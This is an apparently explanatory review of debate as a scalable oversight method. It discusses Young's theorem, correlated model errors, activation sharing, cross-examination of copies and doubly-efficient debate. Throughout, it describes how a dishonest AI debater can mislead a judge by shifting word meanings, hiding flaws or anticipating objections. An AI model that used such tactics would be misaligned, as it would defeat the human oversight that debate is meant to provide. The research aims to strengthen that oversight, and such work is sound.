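Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, calculates how much two models gain by debating instead of answering alone. Young represents each possible answer as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. A model can produce only the answers in its own part of the space, called its subspace. One fixed direction represents what the judge wants, and an answer scores higher the further it points that way. The best score a model can reach alone, K, ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how much of that direction its subspace covers.

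Debate lets the two models combine their subspaces. Let K be the score of the better model, and let η (eta) be the value of the relevant knowledge that only the other model has. This private knowledge lies at right angles to everything the better model covers, so the two combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle:

gain from debate = √(K² + η²) − K.

If the better model scores 0.8 alone, the results are as follows.

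| Private knowledge (η) | Score with debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | about 0.806 | about 0.006 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |

The last row shows the most that debate could add, because no score can exceed 1. When η is small, the gain is roughly η²/2K, so halving η cuts the gain to about a quarter. Debate between two fairly similar models therefore adds little.

Two copies of one model have the same subspace, so η is zero. Young calls this the degenerate case and argues that giving both debaters the same weights, as Irving and colleagues proposed, removes the advantage of debate. A single model that reviews its own answers against written principles would reach the same score as the two copies debating.

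Different knowledge helps only if the debaters reveal it, and Young also shows how competition can discourage them from doing so. Suppose two debaters are discussing whether a drug company is liable for an injury, and one's model has learned mainly from medical texts and the other's mainly from legal ones. Each can contribute what it knows or concentrate on its own case. The answer scores 1 if both contribute, 0.8 if neither does and 0.5 if only one does, and each debater earns this score plus a bonus if it concentrates on its own case. With a bonus of 0.1, the first speaker earns 1 by contributing, because the second then contributes too, and only 0.9 by holding back. With a bonus of 0.3, holding back earns 1.1, so neither contributes and the answer scores 0.8. A strong incentive to win can therefore cancel the benefit of using different models.

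### How different other models are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes. Raw agreement is misleading here. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will still be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues start from a formula that corrects for this:

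similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A score of 0 means the models' errors are unrelated, and a score of 1 means the models are always right and wrong on the same questions. The paper's own measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

The simpler formula also works for two instances of one model. In the research mathematics tests described earlier, GPT-5.5 Pro was right 79% of the time, and two of its runs split on 13% of questions. This gives a similarity of about 0.6. When one run failed, a second run was right about 30% of the time. A different model with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would have been right 79% of the time in those cases.

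Models from different developers are not fully independent. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. A critic from another company may therefore share more of Alice's errors than one would expect, and the problem may grow as models improve.

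The remaining differences between models can still be useful. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, which acted as their supervisors, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, higher than their supervisors' 79.2%. They gained most on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. The stronger models got some questions wrong even after training on the true answers, although their supervisors got them right. When trained on the supervisors' answers instead, the stronger models got 42.2% of these questions right, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passing from the weaker models.

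When the debaters are different models, an AI judge may also favour the one more similar to itself. In one study, Qwen2.5-72B judged a much smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B right 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges in the study favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Two copies of one model are equally similar to any judge, so this bias gives neither an advantage.

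None of these experiments involved a debate. They used multiple-choice questions to measure similarity, and the models are now old. Goel and colleagues also point out that their findings are correlations. They say that to show similarity causes these effects, they would need a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

### What the theorem leaves out

Young's theorem assigns knowledge to models, but a debate takes place between instances. Suppose the judge cares equally about three facts, and the weights store all of them, but Alice recalls only the first two and Bob only the last two. Applying the formula to what each instance can recall gives K = √(2/3), or about 0.82, and η = √(1/3), or about 0.58, so the gain from debate is about 0.18 even though both instances have the same weights. Applying it to the model as a whole gives K = 1 and no gain, because the formula assumes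 that the model already uses everything it stores.

This shows that sharing the same weights doesn't always make η zero in practice. Young partly accepts this and notes that an opponent's argument may bring out knowledge a model had not been using, in which case debaters could do better than the formula predicts. None of this shows that debate is the best way to recover the missing fact, since Alice might also recall it on a second attempt.

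The scores in the theorem are also linear, so each piece of knowledge adds separately to the total. Young defends this as an approximation that works best for small changes around a particular answer. The approximation poorly describes a program that fails on one input or a proof with one false step. A counterexample may reverse the verdict on a program even if it is a tiny part of what a debater knows about it.

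A more serious limitation is that the model assumes a perfect judge. Young argues that the judge's errors make no difference when the debaters share all their knowledge, because debate and self-review then lead to the same result. The training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues is evidence against this. Alice and Bob had the same weights, so η was zero in Young's sense, but the judge stayed reliable for much longer with Bob than without him.

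Young's theorem measures how good an answer two models can reach by pooling what they know, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for a weak judge to check claims. In their example about counting primes, the judge benefits even if both debaters know every count, because one debater leads the judge to a single number the judge can test. Elasky and colleagues found the same kind of benefit in three of their five pairings, even though the proposer and critic had the same weights. Neither case contradicts Young's theorem, which concerns the benefit of pooling knowledge.

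Recent theory shows that Bob can expose a false claim without knowing where the error is. In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice defends a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept it if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says two-thirds of the papers meet both conditions. If the assumption fails this test, at most half of them do, so she has mislabelled at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counts as support. Bob picks a paper at random from those she counts as support, so he has at least a 25% chance of picking a mislabelled one, and Alice must then defend her false claim about it.

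When an argument has several levels, Bob makes this kind of random choice at each level until he reaches a claim that a person can check. If each choice has a 25% chance of success, he needs 16 runs to catch a lie about 99% of the time with one level, and 72 runs with two. Alice could try to make his task harder by claiming that only 50 of 99 papers support her. Bob can then object that a single error would overturn her conclusion, and she loses.

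Bob chooses at random using only what Alice has said openly, so her private notes don't help her. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues' rules work only for arguments that still hold despite some errors, and the number of runs rises quickly with the number of levels. Within those limits, Bob doesn't need to know different things from Alice or have equal access to her reasoning.

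### Reading the opponent's activations

For other arguments, Bob may need to know what Alice knows. Irving and colleagues propose letting each debater see the other's activations from earlier turns, so that "the two agents become one agent competing against itself". Training would have to treat these activations as fixed inputs. Otherwise, training could change Alice's activations in ways that manipulate Bob's next move.

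Sharing activations would give Bob access to everything Alice had worked out or retrieved by that point, including facts she recalled by luck and documents that only she had found. It would not help with a fact that neither debater had recalled. It also would not make them act the same afterwards, since each would continue with its own role and random draws.

Whether Bob can use what he finds in Alice's activations to refute a lie depends on the subject. If Alice has multiplied two large primes and falsely claims that the product has no factor below a certain size, Bob can read the smaller prime in her activations and give it to the judge, who can check that it divides the product. If she is hiding the retraction of a drug trial, her activations may remind him of it, but the judge can't see them, so Bob still needs the journal's notice or some other evidence. If she calls a piece of software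 safe but thinks it is unsafe because it resembles thousands of faulty programs in her training data, Bob may discover the lie but have no argument short enough for the judge to check.

Identical weights make this kind of sharing much easier, because both debaters represent information in the same way. Models with different designs may not, and Young notes that translating between them introduces errors. Debaters built on different models would probably have to share written notes, which may leave out some of what the activations contain. A possible compromise is to use versions of one model with different specialist training, which Young expects to share most of their general knowledge and the same basic way of representing it.

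Sharing also has drawbacks. If it goes both ways, a dishonest Alice can see which objections Bob has thought of and prepare for them. Giving only Bob access would avoid this, but he might still adopt Alice's mistakes. Elasky and colleagues found that when a critic approved a wrong answer, it had usually accepted the proposer's approach, and reading the proposer's private reasoning could make this worse. Bob could reduce the risk by working on the question himself before reading Alice's notes.

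### Cross-examining a copy

Cross-examination, in which Bob questions an earlier copy of Alice, gives him access to some of what she knows. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, developed it after dishonest debaters kept exploiting ambiguous words. One of their examples concerns an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. (Displacement is the volume that the iceberg takes up below the waterline.)

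"The iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and air together. The displacement of the ice alone increases, but this does not mean the water spills over, because the displacement of the ice and air together does not increase. The dishonest debater can switch between these meanings depending on which step the honest debater attacks, and the honest debater may not have room to explain the trick to the judge.

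With cross-examination, the exchange goes as follows, with Alice as the dishonest debater.

1. Bob chooses an earlier statement by Alice and writes a short question about it, such as whether "displacement" includes the air.
2. A copy of Alice, as she was just after she made that statement, answers the question.
3. If the copy says that the word refers to the ice alone, Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says that the air is included, he attacks the claim that displacement increases.
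4. Bob can show the question and answer to the judge if Alice later uses the word differently.

The copy must not have the later context. If it knew which step Bob planned to attack, it could choose whichever meaning protected that step.

The method also relies on Barnes and colleagues' assumption that the two debaters, as copies of each other, "know everything the other knows". Bob can then predict what Alice's copies will say, or at least how often they will give each answer, so he can plan his attack as if she had written down every detail of her argument in advance. If Alice had private notes or ran on a different model, he would have to ask to learn more of these details.

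How much context the copy should lose depends on the question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the debate and ask whether a statement is true or false. This suits a question about the world, such as whether a journal retracted a trial. It may not suit the iceberg question, because an instance with no memory of the argument can only guess what "displacement" meant in it. For that question, the copy needs the context Alice had when she made her statement, including any notes where she chose a meaning.

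Cross-examination does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. If Alice does not know where the flaw in her argument is, her copy does not know either, and asking the copy more questions may not help Bob find the flaw.

### Copies without context in doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses context-free copies in the rules mentioned earlier, which let an honest debater beat an opponent with far more computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge can both do their work in a reasonable amount of time. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole calculation, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob does about as much work as he would to solve the problem himself.

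Many steps depend on human judgement, and people disagree, so another version lets Alice give probabilities. In one example, she reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in one study. Bob can accept this figure or stop the debate to challenge it. If he challenges it, the organisers ask a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, and Bob wins otherwise.

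If Bob accepts the figure, the debaters need a fair random draw to decide whether the review treats the study as flawed. Alice asks a fresh copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a fresh copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which leaves 0.3. That is below 0.75, so the review treats the study as flawed. The result is truly random as long as one of the two numbers is. The copies can't coordinate because neither sees the other's number.

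Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for sampling error. Even an honest Alice will usually be slightly wrong, because she estimates each probability from a limited sample, so the judge rejects her figure only if the error exceeds a set limit. The numbers in the proof are far from practical, though. Even when the final result is no more sensitive to error than the individual judgements behind it, the limit is one part in 600, and the judge would need about 20 million human judgements to check one disputed step.

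### When an honest copy changes its answer

Differences between instances matter more in ordinary cross-examination, where a contradiction counts as a sign of dishonesty. Two honest instances can contradict each other by chance. Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask a question several times, for example ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. Suppose Alice is honest, and each of her copies interprets a word in the usual way 90% of the time. At least one of ten copies would give the unusual answer 65% of the time, so a dishonest Bob could often make her look inconsistent.

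Showing the judge all the answers would be fairer. An honest debater whose copies agreed in 18 of 20 cases would look very different from a liar whose copies split 11 to 9. In their theoretical argument, Barnes and colleagues similarly treat a debater as committed to any answer that its copies give more than half the time.

Counting answers does not separate a liar from an honest debater who is unsure. Asking for a probability would help, because if Alice thinks a statement has a 60% chance of being true, her copies can all say 60%, even though their yes-or-no answers would often conflict. In a later version of the rules, Barnes and Christiano let debaters state probabilities and scored them for accuracy.

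Readers of the original post raised further problems. One copy might answer "dog" and another "canine", so somebody has to decide whether a difference in wording matters. Yes-or-no questions avoid this, but a dishonest debater could ask one so obscure that honest copies would disagree on the answer, even if the question had nothing to do with the debate.

There may also be a problem in training. A dishonest Alice does best if she gives the same answers as her copies and Bob can't predict those answers. But Bob is also a copy, so anything she can use to coordinate with her copies may help him predict what they will say. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and teammates lose if they choose different moves. They think this game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never converge.

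### Turn order, swapped sides and extra attempts

Several simpler measures also make a debate more even, but each removes a different kind of difference.

| Measure | What it evens out | What it does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters speak at the same time | What each has heard when it speaks, and who has the last word | Private notes, luck and assigned sides |
| A second debate with the speaking order reversed | The average advantage of speaking first or last | That advantage within each debate |
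| A second debate with the sides swapped | The average advantage of one debater over the other | Any advantage that belongs to a side |
| More attempts for each debater | Bad luck in recalling or working out a fact | Facts the model never recalls under that prompt |

Simultaneous turns are the only option here that changes what each debater has heard when it speaks. Irving and colleagues warn that simultaneous turns may make the game noisier and harder to learn. Bob also has to wait until the next round to use Alice's claims as cues. Neither debater can answer what the other says in the final round, so both have a reason to save a false claim for the end. The judge could discourage this by ignoring new claims in that round.

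Running the debate again with the speaking order reversed avoids these problems but gives the judge twice as much to read. Irving and colleagues' other suggestion is to give the disadvantaged speaker bonus points, which requires the judge to give a graded score. In Go, the second player receives 6.5 points to make up for moving second, but it is unclear how a judge could score a debate that precisely.

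Swapping sides is much more useful when the debaters run on different models. In debates that Carro and colleagues ran in 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time. A judge who saw only one debate between them might be swayed by o3's skill rather than the truth of its answer. If o3 wins when arguing each side, the judge learns that it is the better debater and that the debates have not settled the question.

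Extra attempts help Bob most when his failures are due to luck. In the earlier example of a liar with five possible lies, Bob had a 40% chance of refuting the safest one. If each failure is independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of two separate Bobs refutes it, and a 78% chance with three. Two are enough to make that lie a losing choice, provided the judge can recognise a sound refutation. Separate Bobs are safer than one Bob with more time, because an instance that starts with the wrong approach may stick to it.

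Each time another copy of Bob examines a claim and finds no flaw, it becomes less likely that the copies are missing one by chance. The claim may be true, or the model may be unable to see the flaw. Another copy would probably find nothing in either case, so it is better to try a critic from a different model next.
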